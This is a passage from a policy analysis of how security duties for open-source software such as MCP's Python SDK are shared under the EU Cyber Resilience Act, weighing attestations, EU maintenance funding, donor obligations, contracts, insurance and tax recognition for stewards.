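Most of these gaps are partial, because someone has a related duty. Nobody has to repair the SDK, for example, but from December 2027 the vendor has to repair new agents that contain it. The teacher who uses the agent at home comes closest to having no protection.

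The transfer creates only one of these gaps, the one in reporting, and it is fairly narrow. It matters most if the SDK's developers learn of an attack several days before any manufacturer does. A remedy aimed only at donations would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Security attestations

Article 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the Act's requirements. A company that builds on the software, a user or a public authority can start or pay for an assessment, so the developers do not have to. By June 2026, the Commission had hired contractors to help develop the programmes, according to its *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026).

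The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wants stewards to earn money from attestations. Suppose 200 vendors would each spend €5,000 checking MCP's Python SDK, or €1 million in all. If one attestation costing €100,000 could replace those checks, the cost would be €500 per vendor. The steward could charge each vendor more than that, spend the surplus on repairs and still save the vendors money.

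But each vendor would prefer to let the other 199 pay and then read the result for free. Keeping the result private would make it easier to charge for, but vendors that didn't pay would go without the information. OSI says the Commission agreed to speed up the programmes but did not explicitly mention funding, although a table in the same article lists the Commission as having noted the possibility of funding.

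The main objection to attestation is that software changes, so the maintainers could introduce the hypothetical flaw a week after an assessor approved the SDK. An attestation would be more useful if the assessor also examined how the project reviews code and handles reports of flaws, but it would still not oblige anyone to fix them. Article 25 also provides no assessment of the specification, because it covers only software. Attestations could help users choose between volunteers' servers, but only if someone paid to assess servers that earn their authors nothing.

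### The EU's open-source strategy

The Commission's open-source strategy of 3 June 2026 proposes to pay for repairs more directly, through an Open Source Maintenance Instrument that would fund the upkeep of essential software. ENISA would help list the components Europe most depends on. The instrument would also support Europe's ability to fork a project. If MCP's maintainers abandoned an SDK, for example, European developers could continue it under another name.

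The Commission expects to raise €2 billion over seven years for the whole strategy, or about €286 million a year. Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026), in *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test*, welcome the maintenance instrument but object that too little money may reach it, because the €2 billion must also cover business support, skills and other programmes. They work for OpenForum Europe, which helped to propose a similar fund costing at least €350 million, more than a sixth of the total. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) also considers the total small. The final amount depends on negotiations over the EU's next budget, so the instrument is unlikely to help in March 2027.

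MCP might also be a poor candidate for European public money. Taxpayers could reasonably ask why the wealthy companies on its foundation's board don't pay for repairs themselves. The money would do more for a widely used server with one volunteer developer.

The Commission plans to measure success partly by the share of listed dependencies that receive support. A project could count towards this target even if its developers took months to fix serious flaws. Repair times would be a better measure, as long as the Commission did not punish projects for finding more flaws.

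### Duties that stay with the donor

A donor could keep some duties for a fixed period after giving a protocol away. For two years, for example, it might have to report exploited flaws that its engineers discover, supply two engineers for urgent repairs and give a year's notice before withdrawing them. At €150,000 per engineer per year, the two engineers would cost €600,000 over the period. The donation agreement could set these terms, and the foundation could enforce them.

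The Cyber Resilience Act's support period for manufacturers is a partial model. A manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer comply must also warn authorities and, as far as possible, users. Article 24 does not require a steward to give notice before it stops supporting a project.

This remedy would close the reporting gap that the transfer creates. It would also protect against suddenly losing expertise that the foundation cannot easily replace. In the incident, Anthropic's engineers would have to warn the authorities on Tuesday no matter who owned the SDK.

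The strongest objection is that the rule would treat donors worse than companies that never donate. A company that keeps a free SDK can stop maintaining it without notice, so a legal duty on donors would give it a reason to keep the SDK and abandon it later instead of donating it. Applying the duty to every company that publishes a widely used SDK would avoid this, but some companies might then publish less free code. A donor that remains responsible for repairs would also have a good argument for keeping control of the project, which could discourage its competitors from joining.

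Companies already worry that helping a software project will make them responsible for it. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to confirm that giving a project only incidental support would not make a company its steward, but the final guidance did not confirm this. A duty limited to reporting and notice would be less likely to discourage companies from helping than one that included repairs. It would also take little work, since the donor would not have to write code.

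### Contracts and insurance

Contracts can create duties that no statute imposes. A vendor could pay an engineering company to fix serious SDK flaws within 48 hours, whether or not the official maintainers acted. According to Orrick, offering paid support separately from free software does not in itself place that software on the market. A company could therefore sell such support without automatically becoming the SDK's manufacturer.

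The bookkeeping firm could also ask the vendor to cover its clients' losses, but the firm has little bargaining power. If the vendor's standard terms limited its liability to one year's fees, €1,200, the firm could recover less than 3% of the €42,000. Larger customers such as banks can demand better terms. Their demands might improve the agent for everyone, because a vendor is unlikely to maintain a less secure version for small customers.

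Insurance would help the clients more directly, since an insurer can pay even if the firm cannot. The insurer can also require precautions, such as a second person's approval for payments above €1,000. That rule would have saved both clients' money, because the agent could not have completed either payment by itself.

A single SDK flaw is difficult for insurers because it can affect thousands of customers at once. If 5,000 insured firms each suffered the same loss as this one, the claims would total €210 million. Insurers may respond by limiting what they pay for widespread attacks, so cover could be weakest for the kind of failure that a shared protocol makes possible.

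### Recognition and funding for stewards

Schoo and colleagues want German law to officially recognise stewards, whatever their current legal form, and to support them with public money, tax relief and limits on liability. They argue that the Cyber Resilience Act gives stewards work that protects the public but provides no payment for it. In their brief for the German Informatics Society, they recommend adding digital commons and the security of digital infrastructure to the charitable purposes in German tax law. They would also let projects pay experts a tax-free allowance for voluntary work.

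The brief overstates stewards' duties when it says they must repair vulnerabilities continuously and on time. Article 24 requires only a policy that encourages repairs, so a tax break for every steward could reward an organisation that had written a good policy but employed nobody to fix code. German tax relief would also do little for the American foundation that holds MCP.

Limits on liability would reassure small foundations, but EU product liability law already exempts most free software, and stewards cannot be fined under the Cyber Resilience Act. A further exemption would mainly remove negligence claims, which are among the few that someone in the teacher's position could still bring against an SDK's owner. A limit might be easier to justify if it protected only stewards that repaired known flaws promptly.

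The Commission's strategy includes a toolkit for setting up foundations, a study of common EU rules for them and a new European organisation to look after software that the EU develops or helps to fund. The Eclipse Foundation's *Europe Chooses Open Source* (2026) supports funding for long-term stewardship but opposes routing European projects through a single new body. It argues that several independent foundations would be more resilient and that existing ones have the necessary experience. The Eclipse Foundation is itself a large foundation based in Brussels, so it would be well placed to receive the money.

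For MCP, what a funded foundation has to do matters more than how many foundations there are. The European Commission intends to count the stewardship organisations it helps to create or support, but that count doesn't measure how many flaws they repair. The Commission could instead fund stewards only if they employ security engineers. Those engineers could fix the SDK for all 200 vendors, and their work would make the foundation responsible for reporting exploited flaws.
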